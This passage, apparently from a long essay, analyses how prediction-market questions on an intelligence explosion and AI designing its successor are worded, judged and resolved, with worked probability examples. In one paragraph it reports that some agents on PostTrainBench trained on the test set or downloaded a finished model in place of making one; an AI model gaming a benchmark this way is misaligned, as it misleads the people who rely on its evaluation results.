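Under the criteria, models should be "vastly more capable" on the same hardware and training budget, and a strict resolver could insist on that. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope on which 100 times the effective compute adds about 30 points on the Epoch index, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That is a big improvement, but reasonable people would disagree about whether it makes a model "vastly" more capable.

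Raising the threshold wouldn't fix the problem, because how hard any fixed threshold is to meet depends on which estimate of the ordinary rate is right. A requirement of 10,000-fold in five years is demanding if the ordinary rate is threefold a year, but if it is tenfold a year, AI would meet the requirement in four years at that rate.

### The share of the work

Because the first condition is so weak, the answer to Dulaman's question depends mostly on whether AI does "≥50–80%" of the effective "brainpower" in frontier research. It isn't clear how the question would resolve at 65%, or how anyone would measure brainpower.

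One natural way to measure AI's share of the work is to compare what researchers produce with and without it. If AI doubles their output, it accounts for half of the total, and if it multiplies their output by five, it accounts for 80%. But Dulaman gives a productivity gain of "say 2–5×" as an example of *moderate* automation that should resolve NO, unless AI does the large majority of the work. Measured this way, the example for NO covers the same range as the threshold for YES. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would put AI's share at 75%, and traders on both sides could quote the criteria in their favour.

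We may already have passed the threshold if the measure is who first writes the code. But if the measure is who comes up with the important ideas, a laboratory could be far below 50% even when AI writes all the code. A researcher who spends one hour choosing an experiment and leaves an AI agent to run it for a hundred hours contributes about 1% of the time, but possibly most of the value.

The share of research done by AI is also a poor sign of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose AI does 90% of frontier research in 2035 and software improves threefold a year, the same rate as in 2024. Both of Dulaman's numerical conditions would hold without any acceleration. The resolver could still choose NO because the text also refers to an "explosive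 dynamic" and to AI breakthroughs that quickly lead to more breakthroughs. That would be sensible, but a trader who had looked only at the numbers would have bought YES.

### Shorter and shorter doubling times

A more direct test would track how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If efficiency triples every year, a doubling takes 7.6 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the first six take 7.6, 6.8, 6.1, 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5 months. Efficiency then reaches a 100-fold gain in 3.2 years, compared with 4.2 at a constant pace, so the total gain after five years is much less informative than the change in pace.

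The test needs several years of data because nobody can date a doubling exactly. Suppose each date has a standard error of one month. The difference between two consecutive doubling times involves three dates, one of which counts twice, so its standard error is √6, or about 2.4 months. The first real reduction is 0.8 months, too small to detect. Comparing the first three doublings with the next three works better. They take 20.5 and 15.0 months, a difference of 5.5 months with the same standard error. If progress were steady, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 80 attempts.

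This takes about three years of data, or about four if the dates are uncertain by two months. A much faster explosion would be visible sooner. If each doubling took half as long as the last, four doublings would fit into 14 months and the pattern would be unmistakable.

A single drop in the doubling time isn't enough to show an intelligence explosion, because progress might become three times as fast when AI first takes over a large part of the research and then stay at that rate. The test also has to allow time for improvements to feed back. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. If that delay is six months, a three-year record covers only about six rounds of feedback.

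Doubling times can also shorten because laboratories spend more. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year in laboratory staff and about 3.3-fold in the world's stock of AI chips. A test would have to show that progress accelerated more than this extra effort explains. Laboratories would need to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents over time, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on AI agents. A slowdown in chip supply would make this easier to test, because if software progress kept accelerating, extra chips could not be the explanation.

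In METR's pilot study of August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of effective training compute at more than tenfold a year. Tripling that rate on a logarithmic scale would mean growth of more than a thousandfold a year. The question measures acceleration because it compares the new growth rate with the old one, but it doesn't isolate software progress, since effective compute also includes hardware.

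### Judging during the event or afterwards

MalachiteEagle's question can resolve YES if an explosion "has taken place, or is taking place". This avoids a long wait, but a resolver might mistake two years of astonishing progress for an explosion. If progress then stalls, the YES resolution will have been wrong.

The deadline causes the opposite error, a false NO. Evidence must exist by 1 January 2035, and a mild acceleration takes three or four years to detect even with prompt measurements. In practice the measurements lag. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still using a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress because the training compute of later models is uncertain. With a similar two-year lag, the question would probably resolve NO even if a mild explosion began in 2031.

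Dulaman separates the deadline for the event from the date of judgement. The five-year window must end before 2040, but the resolver can wait for later studies. This is better for anything that takes years to measure, although traders may have to wait into the 2040s for a resolution. The question can still resolve YES early if there is "broad recognition" of an explosion. The resolver can also choose the most favourable five years in hindsight. Ordinary progress is so close to the threshold on some measures that one or two unusually fast years could push the best window over 100-fold even if the average window falls short.

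### A leaderboard score as a substitute

The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare has a contract, *AI capability growth this year?*, that resolves without such a judgement. It pays out if any AI model reaches a given score on the LM Arena leaderboard before 2027, which anyone can check in a minute. In a copy from 16 February 2026, the prices were 99% for a score of 1500, 79% for 1550 and 43% for 1600.

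Despite its title, the contract measures a level, not a rate of growth. It resolves the same way whether a model reaches 1600 in December through steady progress or a sudden acceleration, and whether people or AI did the research.

The score is also relative. A lead of 100 points over another model means winning about 64% of users' votes between the two. Progress stops showing up once users can't tell the answers apart. Suppose they can see a difference on only one question in five and split their votes evenly on the rest. A new model that wins every vote on the questions where they see a difference gets 60% of all votes, a lead of about 70 points over the old model, whether it is slightly better or vastly superhuman.

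A model could also gain points by writing longer answers with more headings, because the contract uses the version of the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

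## Tests for an AI that designs its successor

A new model is easier to point to than an acceleration, because it has a name and usually a release date. Questions about an AI designing its successor ought to be easier to resolve for that reason, but most of them run together three claims:

- An AI *could* design its successor. It would succeed if someone gave it the job.
- An AI *did* design its successor. Someone gave it the job, and a new model came out.
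- The successor was better *because* an AI designed it. More chips or human researchers alone would not have produced as good a model.

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that some AI will be able to design its successor by the end of 2028. If one can, the trader sees a 50% chance that a laboratory lets it try in time, and if a laboratory does, a 40% chance that the result is better because of the AI. The right prices for the three claims are then 60%, 30% and 12%.

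### Clark's forecast

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a 60% chance or better that AI research and development with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028, in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He gave 30% for 2027. Together, these figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is about 43% (30/70).

The essay describes the required event in two ways. Near the beginning, it describes an AI "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end, a frontier model "able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Training a successor can require much less than building one, since a model that launches a training run from a recipe that people wrote has trained a successor without designing it. The word "plausibly" also makes the first description easier to satisfy, because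 it may be enough that informed people find the ability believable.

Neither description requires the successor to be better. That condition comes from the press coverage. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected a system that people could tell to "make a better version of yourself", and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* described the forecast as being about "a more powerful successor". A question based on the interview would set a harder test than one based on the essay.

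Clark's evidence is mostly about parts of the job of designing a successor. On CORE-Bench, where an AI has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. PostTrainBench comes closer to building a successor, because agents have to fine-tune small open models. The best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that professional researchers made.

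Clark concludes from this that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is unsure how much of the research it can automate. He thinks engineering may be nearly enough. He says the field advances mostly when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that ideas as significant as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) are rare.

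A published reply, *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, puts the chance below 10%. It accepts that by 2028 leading laboratories will probably use agents to write much of their code, plan experiments and run them in large batches. But it argues that running the whole project also requires choosing research directions, dividing up scarce compute, selecting the data, and working out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

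In a simplified example, an agent that gets each task right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing a 200-task project without an error. If it also catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors rises to 82%. Scores on separate tasks help estimate the 99%, but the forecast depends just as much on the repair rate.

The reply also cites harder benchmarks. When the reply appeared, no model had fully solved any task on ProgramBench, which involves writing whole programs. That is weak evidence about 2028, given how quickly CORE-Bench went from hard to solved. The cheating on PostTrainBench is a bigger problem for question writers. Some agents trained on the test set, and others downloaded a finished model instead of making one.

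Markets on engineering skill are therefore a poor guide to Clark's forecast. Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, for example, concerns "intern-level" work such as turning a paper into a rough implementation, adjusting training settings and plotting the results, which an AI could do well without being able to decide what to build next.

Other forecasts for the same date may differ from Clark's 60% partly because they define the event differently. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a bit below 30% for full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines full or nearly full automation as AI advancing the field without human help at least about as fast as human labour would. Clark's definition sets no minimum speed, so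 an AI that needed four years to produce a successor would meet his definition but not Redwood's.

### An ability that nobody uses

No platform seems to have a market based on Clark's forecast. The closest is Manifold's question on whether AI research will be mostly autonomous by June 2027, but that question is about published papers, and a lab that had automated the design of its next model might well publish nothing about it.

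A market on the forecast as Clark wrote it would be hard to resolve. One reader of the reply wondered how anyone would know that "Opus 7 could create Opus 8", since Anthropic is not going to try it. A frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a laboratory with both good agents and good researchers has good reason to use both, so the ability could exist for years without a demonstration that excludes human researchers.

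This also affects what a failed forecast would mean. Clark writes that if automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. That conclusion follows only if no AI could do the research, because laboratories may have had a capable AI and still kept their staff.

Some forecasters use a hypothetical choice because they lack a demonstration. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI timelines, has a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Managers could say in a survey which they would choose, but choosing the AI wouldn't show that the engineers are dispensable. If the engineers alone would produce 1 unit of work, the AI alone 1.2 units, and the two together 5, the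 company would keep the AI, but laying off the engineers would cut its output by 76%.

### Programs that program AIs

Metaculus has an older question of the "could" type, *When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?* The community's estimate was 24 April 2028, with 627 forecasters, according to a 15 October 2025 copy of Metaculus' question page *Forecasting AI Futures*.

The question resolves on the date when an AI exists that "could (if it chose to!)" comply with a request to build a general-purpose programming system. That programming system must itself be able to write, "from scratch", a deep-learning system that transcribes human speech.

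The forecast date depends heavily on how one reads "from scratch". Some commenters on the question argue that AI already meets the condition. Public collections of speech recordings are easy to download, a standard training script takes fewer than a hundred lines, and any modern coding model can write one. Building the programming system works the same way with collections of code, except that it takes an enormous amount of computing power. On this reading, the AI needs no new ideas. If "from scratch" means that the AI has to come up with a new architecture, the condition is far harder to meet, and the date could be many years later. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI could therefore give dates as far apart as 2026 and 2035 because they read the phrase differently.

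The criteria also don't require the new system to be better than the AI that designed it. An AI could follow a published recipe from 2023 and produce a programming system much weaker than itself, and the question would still resolve. In the background text, the question's author reasons that an AI able to design a system that designs other systems could presumably design upgrades to itself, and that recursive self-improvement would follow. But finding a better design takes a different skill from following a known one. A coding model can produce any number of random architectures that run but perform badly.

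A similar question resolved much earlier than forecasters expected. Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) resolved as 7 July 2021. The community's median was November 2026, and it had put only a 25% chance on a date before late March 2023.

A "could" question needs a trial that somebody actually runs. It might read:

> This question resolves YES if, before 1 January 2029, an outside evaluator publishes a trial in which an AI system designs a language model and trains it from random starting weights, with no human help after the initial instruction. The model must score at least as well on unseen tests as one that professional researchers made with the same compute in the same time.

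Random starting weights rule out downloading a finished model, and the unseen tests rule out training on the answers. The time limit serves the same purpose as Redwood's condition on speed. The wording excludes any AI that nobody tests, including one that a laboratory keeps to itself. It also lets a small model count, which fits Clark's expectation that a proof of concept will come before a frontier model, but success with a small model supports a weaker conclusion. For example, Clark describes a team of agents that beat a human baseline on a small-scale alignment research problem, using a method that did not yet carry over to a production model.

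### How much human involvement is too much

The phrase "no human involved" is the hard part of judging whether an AI *did* design its successor. Taken literally, it would exclude Clark's own example, because a person has to tell the system to make a better version of itself.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the deliberately conservative assumption that AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it. Under that assumption, a question that allows people to do 1% of the work resolves YES in about 2032, but a question read literally, as allowing no human work, never does.

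A better approach is to go through what people do. Current systems rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress, according to Scientific American. A one-sentence goal leaves the design to the AI, but forty pages specifying the architecture and the data would contain most of the design. The Manifold question on autonomous research allows fewer than ten short instructions. In an example that would resolve YES, a person reads the agent's draft on how one type of model scales on coding tasks and says "also try it on math". That seems fair for a paper, but for a new model, even so few instructions could settle most of the important choices.

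People should be allowed to supply the compute, since forbidding it would rule out almost everything. Somebody has to provide chips, memory and power, schedule the run and replace hardware that fails. An AI that did all this itself would have to buy or steal a data centre, which would be much stranger than the event Clark has in mind. But the amount of compute should be fixed in advance, because managers who can look at early results and decide which projects get more chips are steering the research.

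Approval can be the most important role in designing a successor. Suppose an AI proposes ten designs whose true gains scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2%. A design picked at random gains nothing on average, but the best of the ten gains about 3.1%. If a researcher can recognise the best one, the whole expected improvement comes from the researcher's choice, even though the AI did all the drafting. Under the Manifold question, people may approve or reject at natural checkpoints, so this would count as autonomous.

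A veto on safety grounds doesn't have this effect as long as it ends the project. That suggests wording like this:

> This question resolves YES if an auditor with access to the logs confirms that an AI system chose the architecture, data and training method of a new frontier model and ran its training. People may state the goal in up to 100 words, provide an amount of compute they set in advance, replace broken hardware, and stop the project for safety reasons. They may not choose between designs or repair the training run.

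This test excludes an AI that could have designed its successor but wasn't used to do so. It also excludes a laboratory whose staff choose the best of several AI designs, which may be how laboratories work for a long time. It would count a successor that is worse than its predecessor, because it doesn't mention quality.

### Whether the AI was the main reason

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published about 30 questions to get people to replace vague opinions with predictions that could turn out false. A Manifold user made a market from one of them, on whether most improvements in the best AI systems come directly from the previous generation. As of 17 December 2025, the market had three traders, and the probability was 41% by 1 January 2027 and 66% by 1 January 2030.

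The question is meant to establish whether AI is more like computer chips or dinner plates, the two products compared in the background. Better chips help people design the next chips, so progress builds on itself, while having plates doesn't help anyone make more of them.

Several things count towards YES, provided that the improvement is significant:

- using the previous generation to design architectures, write faster training code or find new ideas
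- using it to select training data or to generate more
- using it in some form of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Spending more money on faster chips does not count. It isn't clear what happens if the previous generation designed the chips.

The data clause makes the question much easier to satisfy, since synthetic data was already routine, as one commenter pointed out. A model that writes a billion practice problems does little that resembles design, but its contribution counts in full. People can also be involved throughout, since the criteria are worded in terms of what "we" do with the old system. Carlini's questionnaire, by contrast, defines an AI system as one that receives no human input.

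The title and the criteria also set different thresholds for AI's contribution, "most improvements" in the title and "the main reason" in the criteria. Suppose a new generation is 12 times as good as the last by some measure such as effective compute, and that better hardware contributed a factor of 2, human research another factor of 2, and AI research a factor of 3. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. AI's share is then ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%, and the other two get 28% each. AI is the largest single cause but accounts for less than half of the gain, so the answer is NO by the title and YES by the criteria.

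Counting in plain units, from 1 up to 12, is also defensible, but unlike with logarithms, AI's share then depends on the order. If AI comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 11 units gained. If it comes last, it raises the total from 4 to 12, which is 8 of the 11. The factors themselves are also open to argument, because AI might have produced only a 1.5-fold gain without people to direct it, or the human researchers only a 1.5-fold gain without AI tools.

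| How the credit is divided | AI's share | "Most improvements" | "Main reason" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 44% | NO | YES |
| Plain units, AI first and human research last | 18% | NO | NO |
| Plain units, AI last | 73% | YES | YES |
| Logarithms, with credit to people for directing the AI | 16% | NO | NO |
| Logarithms, with credit to AI for helping the people | 56% | YES | YES |

The choice of categories can also change which cause ranks largest. If someone splits AI's threefold gain equally into "synthetic data" and "new algorithms", each gets 22%, and hardware and human research become the joint largest causes.

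It would help to ask forecasters for a range for AI's share instead of a yes or no, with the method of calculation fixed beforehand. Half of Carlini's questionnaire uses ranges, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes a weakness in them. Carlini asked for ranges that people were 90% sure of, and the answers about AI in programming contests were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could be right.

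None of this supplies the factors of 2, 2 and 3, which in practice nobody would know. To measure them properly, a laboratory would have to train a model for every combination of old and new hardware budget, with and without the human ideas, and with and without the AI's ideas. That is eight training runs. A yes-or-no question about cause can get by with three:

> This question resolves YES if a model designed by an AI system beats two other models trained with the same compute: one that uses the previous generation's recipe, and one that uses the best recipe the laboratory's researchers could produce in the same time without that AI system.

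Running the old recipe on the new chips controls for hardware improvements. In the example, the old recipe would give a 2-fold gain, the researchers' recipe a 4-fold gain, and the AI's recipe a 12-fold gain if it builds on theirs. The question would resolve YES without anyone having to decide whether 44% is "most".

This wording excludes a successor that beats its predecessor only because it used more chips. It also excludes one that is only as good as what people would have built, even if the AI built it at a hundredth of the cost. No laboratory is likely to pay for two extra frontier models to settle a forecasting question, so the comparison would have to use small copies, and an idea that helps only at full size would not count.

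## Who decides the outcome

A forecast can depend heavily on who judges the result, as the history of Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?* shows. Nathan Helm-Burger posted the question before GPT-5 existed. He wrote the rules, bet on YES and was to judge the result himself. The question had 190 traders in a copy from 7 February 2026, compared with two for the three-cycle question.

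### Rules written in the comments

Unlike the three-cycle question, the criteria require GPT-5 to go through several steps of clear improvement, and the later steps must be "demonstrably better at making further improvements than the earlier steps". Gains that soon level off don't count, and Helm-Burger gives GPT-4 with Reflexion as an example. The criteria are otherwise lenient. GPT-5 may use external code and memory, and it can succeed without any new science by combining published work that isn't yet part of the model.

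The only number in the criteria came from a trader's questions. Noa Nabeshima asked in the Manifold comments how much computing power the improvements could use. Helm-Burger first answered that a step should use less compute than an equal gain had required during training. Nabeshima pressed him for a percentage of GPT-5's training compute and suggested 3%, 10%, 30% or 50%. Helm-Burger chose 3% because he thought anything larger would be implausible to measure.

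The cap is so tight that if each step took 1% of the training compute, only two steps would fit under it, allowing just one comparison between an earlier and a later step. At the end of 2023, Helm-Burger wrote that he expected an advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to take 50–100% of the original training compute. He still expected clear early signs below 3%, so the market was about those signs. The judge would also need to know how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-5, and laboratories rarely publish that figure.

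In another comment he loosened the test, writing that the trend of improvement had to be at least linear, meaning that it must not slow down. Suppose GPT-5 goes through three steps with the same compute and gains two points each time. That linear trend passes the test in the comment but arguably fails the one in the description, because the third step was no better than the first. A judge could still say that the last two points were harder to gain, and so rule YES under both tests.

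### A judge with 98% of the YES shares

Helm-Burger widened the question by adding a note to its description. A commenter, Gen, objected that the original was "hyper-specific" and that the change favoured Helm-Burger, the creator, who held 98% of about 18,200 YES shares. Another trader said that if other AIs mattered, they belonged in their own market. Helm-Burger replied "fair", removed the note and said he would make a separate market.

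He held about 17,800 shares, which would pay Ṁ17,800 if the question resolved YES and nothing if it resolved NO. Every percentage point he added to the chance of YES was therefore worth about Ṁ178 to him. Nothing in the exchange suggests bad faith, and he gave way as soon as traders complained. He had also offered to bring in a third-party arbiter and settle the details closer to the closing date. But he didn't name one, so traders couldn't find out how the arbiter would read the rules.

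### After GPT-5 came out

OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date on which Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) resolved. Helm-Burger's market hardly moved, standing at 15% on 30 November 2024, 14% on 16 April 2025 and 16% on 7 February 2026. According to its description, the market will close as soon as someone can evaluate the question, but it was still open six months after the release. It is unclear whether Helm-Burger has ruled since.

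Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025) had a simpler test, which was whether OpenAI made that claim at the release. It resolved NO on 8 August, one day after the release.

Helm-Burger's question is about what GPT-5 will be able to do if it is as big an improvement on GPT-4 as GPT-4 was on GPT-3, and that condition may not have been met. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found that the year's progress, including GPT-5, "didn't involve any very large jumps". The description doesn't explain how to resolve the market if the condition wasn't met. Taken literally, the question would then have no answer and the market should be cancelled. In a comment, however, Helm-Burger described the big step as an assumption of his own that "isn't part of the resolution criteria", so a disappointing GPT-5 would mean the market resolves NO.

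The two readings lead to different prices. Before the release, a trader might have seen a 10% chance that GPT-5 would be a big step and improve itself, a 40% chance that it would be a big step but not improve itself, and a 50% chance that it would be a small step. If a small step means NO, the fair price is 10%. If it means N/A, traders get their stakes back in half of all cases, so the fair price depends only on the other half and is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%.

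The judge also has to find out what happened. Helm-Burger defended his bet in a post, *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, and one reply pointed out that OpenAI might already be using GPT-4 to improve itself without telling anyone. Helm-Burger agreed that the market could be difficult to resolve. He wrote that it might have to resolve N/A unless the improvement was dramatic enough for outsiders to notice, OpenAI announced it, or the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested for it.

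He was about 95% confident in an easier version of the claim. In that version, a laboratory spends millions of dollars on a system in which the model turns research papers into code, tries the code on small models and tests the promising ideas at larger scale. He expected about one suggestion in 1,000 to work. Another reply warned that at this rate even slightly unreliable tests would mostly find false improvements. If the tests pass every good idea and 1% of the bad ones, about ten out of eleven apparent improvements are false, and a judge who saw only a list of successes could easily be fooled.

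### What the price measures

A trader in such a market has to forecast the event and the ruling. Let p be the probability that the event happens, a the chance that the judge rules YES if it has happened, and b the chance that the judge rules YES if it hasn't. Then:

chance of a YES ruling = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the event has a probability of 20%, and the judge rules YES in 90% of true cases and 15% of false ones. The fair price is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%. Mistaken YES rulings account for 12 of those 30 points, so two in five YES rulings would be wrong. With this judge, the price should never fall below 15%, even if everyone is sure the event is impossible.

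Someone who wants the probability of the event has to calculate it from the price, using p = (price − b) / (a − b). The examples below do this for different judges, with invented error rates and a price of 16%, the last one known for the GPT-5 market.

| Judge | YES if it happened | YES if it didn't | Implied probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Lenient | 90% | 15% | 1% |
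| Careful | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| Wants overwhelming proof | 50% | 1% | 31% |

When an event is unlikely, false YES rulings affect the price far more than missed ones. If the event's probability p is 5%, adding one percentage point to b, the chance of a YES ruling when the event hasn't happened, raises the price by 0.95 points. Adding one point to a, the chance of a YES ruling when it has happened, raises the price by 0.05. Traders who think recursive self-improvement is unlikely should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how likely the judge is to rule YES when it hasn't happened.

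### Handing the ruling to someone else

A creator can avoid a conflict of interest by naming an outside judge. The Manifold market on "major progress" towards AI that builds better AI resolves according to the verdict of Rob Toews, a venture capitalist who made the prediction in Forbes. The creator promises to accept his verdict even if everyone else disagrees, and may bet because they have "no power over the resolution". A copy from Manifold dated 31 January 2025 shows a price of 50% with 13 traders. The price had risen to 74% by September.

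At the end of the year, in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) graded his own prediction "Right", which means YES under the market's rule. He cited three start-ups whose systems had written papers that passed blind review, OpenAI's plan to build an AI researcher, and several new companies devoted to recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that "no one has gotten this to work yet".

Toews's verdict is defensible because he had predicted "major progress" rather than success. His original article named an AI-written paper at a top conference as the most meaningful milestone, and one of the three papers did get into the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference. He wasn't a lenient grader overall, either. He marked five of his ten predictions as wrong, including one that robotaxis would win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five large US cities,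 where he counted three. Unlike the robotaxi prediction, though, "major progress" has no numerical threshold. The same market creator is using Toews as the judge again for 2026, in markets such as Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*.

An AI manages Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*. Traders can suggest options, ask what an option means or submit evidence that it should resolve, and the AI searches the web and the social network X before it responds. Suggested options get more quality control than most questions on Manifold. The AI turned down one about hidden backdoors in popular language models, partly because "popular" and "backdoor" were too vague.

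The AI also makes mistakes. When a trader asked for more specific criteria, it rewrote five options at once. The option on an international agreement to restrict frontier AI research now has a title that requires the United States and China, but its text accepts any two of eight listed powers. A treaty between Britain and France would therefore satisfy the text but not the title. The criteria for an announcement of AGI by Anthropic refer to the company's "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)", but ASL stands for AI Safety Level, which grades how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. Astral Codex Ten had discussed a proposal to let language models write resolution criteria, because they can work through tedious edge cases, and had joked about the first time one would hallucinate.

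If the agreement option turns out to be ambiguous, Manifold's moderators decide. Manifold wrote in an early FAQ that nothing would happen if a creator resolved a market wrongly or never resolved it. Under later rules, moderators can correct a ruling if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria, but they can only comment if the ruling is defensible, "even if poorly". A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. For a repeat offence, moderators cancel or correct the result and report the creator, who may face a fine or a ban.

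Under these rules, a doubtful YES in the GPT-5 market would probably have stood. Suppose GPT-5 had improved itself in three equal steps and Helm-Burger had accepted that linear trend as enough for YES. Traders holding NO could have quoted the market's description against him, but he could have quoted his own comment in reply.

Sometimes the platform is responsible for resolving a question from the start. According to its page, the three-cycle question on Manifold is managed and resolved by Manifold. Nobody with a stake in the author's forecast makes the ruling, but someone at Manifold will have to decide whether a gain of 5% is relative or in percentage points.

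Metaculus gives question authors no say in the resolution, and it rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. In 15 minutes an administrator can read a news report or look up a leaderboard, but can't audit the logs of a training run, so the rule favours questions about what people have published. Staff resolved NMorrison's 2023 question on self-improving agents five days after it closed. Professional judges still use judgment, and in its competitions Metaculus decides every resolution "at its sole discretion".

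Polymarket's token vote spreads the decision over many people. Voters stake their UMA, and the losing side's stake goes to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote. The best guess is usually that they will vote for the truth, but this is less reliable when the truth is hard to determine. A voter who is convinced that an AI has improved itself has a financial incentive to vote NO if most others are likely to find the evidence too weak.

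Polymarket asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States, and Astral Codex Ten considers the way the question was resolved a real breakdown. Voters first decided that an apparent agreement in February 2025 didn't count. In March, holders of YES shares tried again when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. An employee recommended NO with two minutes left, which was too late to change the vote. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to YES, the likely winner, and YES won with 99%.

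### Why let one person decide?

Exact rules can also give the wrong answer. Kalshi's market on whether the US government would forgive student debt carefully defined broad relief, but also required an executive order or a law. The government announced relief by another route, and traders who had correctly forecast it lost money, according to a reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*. A judge with discretion could have followed the question's intent.

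This matters more for recursive self-improvement, because nobody knows in advance what form it will take. If GPT-5 had shown ten accelerating steps using 4% of its training compute, Helm-Burger's cap would have required the question to resolve NO, even though he chose that cap only because larger amounts seemed hard to measure.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has published rules for resolving his own markets, to make his discretion more predictable. If a question is ambiguous, he looks for the resolution that fits its spirit and what traders could reasonably have expected. If the wording is specific, he follows it, even when that makes it much harder for one side to win. In a market that depends on his opinion, his judgment is final, and he warns traders to "know your judge". He doesn't trade in such markets until the minute he resolves them. If he trades in a market earlier, he treats it as fully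 objective and sends any serious dispute to a neutral third party.

Under that last rule, Helm-Burger would have had to give up either his shares or his role as judge. When nobody can establish the answer, Mowshowitz's default is to resolve the market to its own price, excluding any manipulation, if he finds that price reasonable. At 16%, each YES share in the GPT-5 market would pay Ṁ0.16, and Helm-Burger's 17,800 shares, if he still had them, would bring him about Ṁ2,850. Traders who expect this outcome only need to guess what other traders will pay and no longer need a view about GPT-5.

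Some creators write questions about their own opinions. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) includes the option "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025", which stood at 93% in a copy from 16 June 2026. Another option depends on whether the creator will consider a Chinese model the best at coding. He explained that he would judge this by difficult tasks from his own work and mostly ignore cost and speed.

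A user in Manifold's *Share markets you think were exceptionally well-run* praised wording such as "will I think" for making clear that a question is subjective. In the formula, the creator's opinion becomes the event, so an honest creator never misjudges it. The price then gives the chance that one person will be impressed, and a reader who cares about computer use must still judge how closely that person's opinion matches the facts.

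The same user complained about questions that look objective but have an unreasonably strict judge. One market, on whether a language model could draw a pentagon, didn't resolve because the model sometimes failed, even though traders supplied many successful drawings. A question about whether GPT-5 is "capable" of improving itself could lead to the same dispute. If it succeeds in three runs out of ten, judges may disagree about whether it has to succeed reliably to count as capable.

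James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, defends letting people create a market, trade in it and resolve it by their own judgment. He thinks the system largely works and that having no gatekeeper is a big reason for the site's success, though he recalls that almost everyone thought the idea was crazy at first. Traders who dislike a ruling can avoid that creator's markets. Some questions exist only because of this freedom, since Metaculus would reject them for taking too long to resolve.

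### Forecasting the judge

The threat of losing future traders is most effective at keeping creators fair when they resolve many markets. It is weaker when a creator has one large position in a question that runs for years, because a single ruling can be worth more to them than traders' goodwill. It also doesn't compensate people who have already lost money through an unfair ruling.

*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, by someone who works in finance, objects more broadly that if the resolution depends on the judge, traders profit from knowing about the judge, and the price carries less information about the world. On a question about whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons, a hedge fund with a lot of money at stake would research the sympathies of the question's author towards Russia and Ukraine. On a question about recursive self-improvement, it would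 check whether the question's author had been predicting it for years. Helm-Burger had published his arguments for YES, so traders at least knew his view.

Judges can also surprise people after the event. The post's example is a market on an annual event at the web forum LessWrong, where someone can take down the front page by pressing a button. Traders forecast how much of the day would pass before that happened. The page went down within a few hours, so traders who noticed could bet on an answer of 10% or less while the market was at about 20%. But a bug had let an unauthorised user press the button, so the organiser decided that the press didn't count, and the market rose to about 30%. The market's creator eventually cancelled it.

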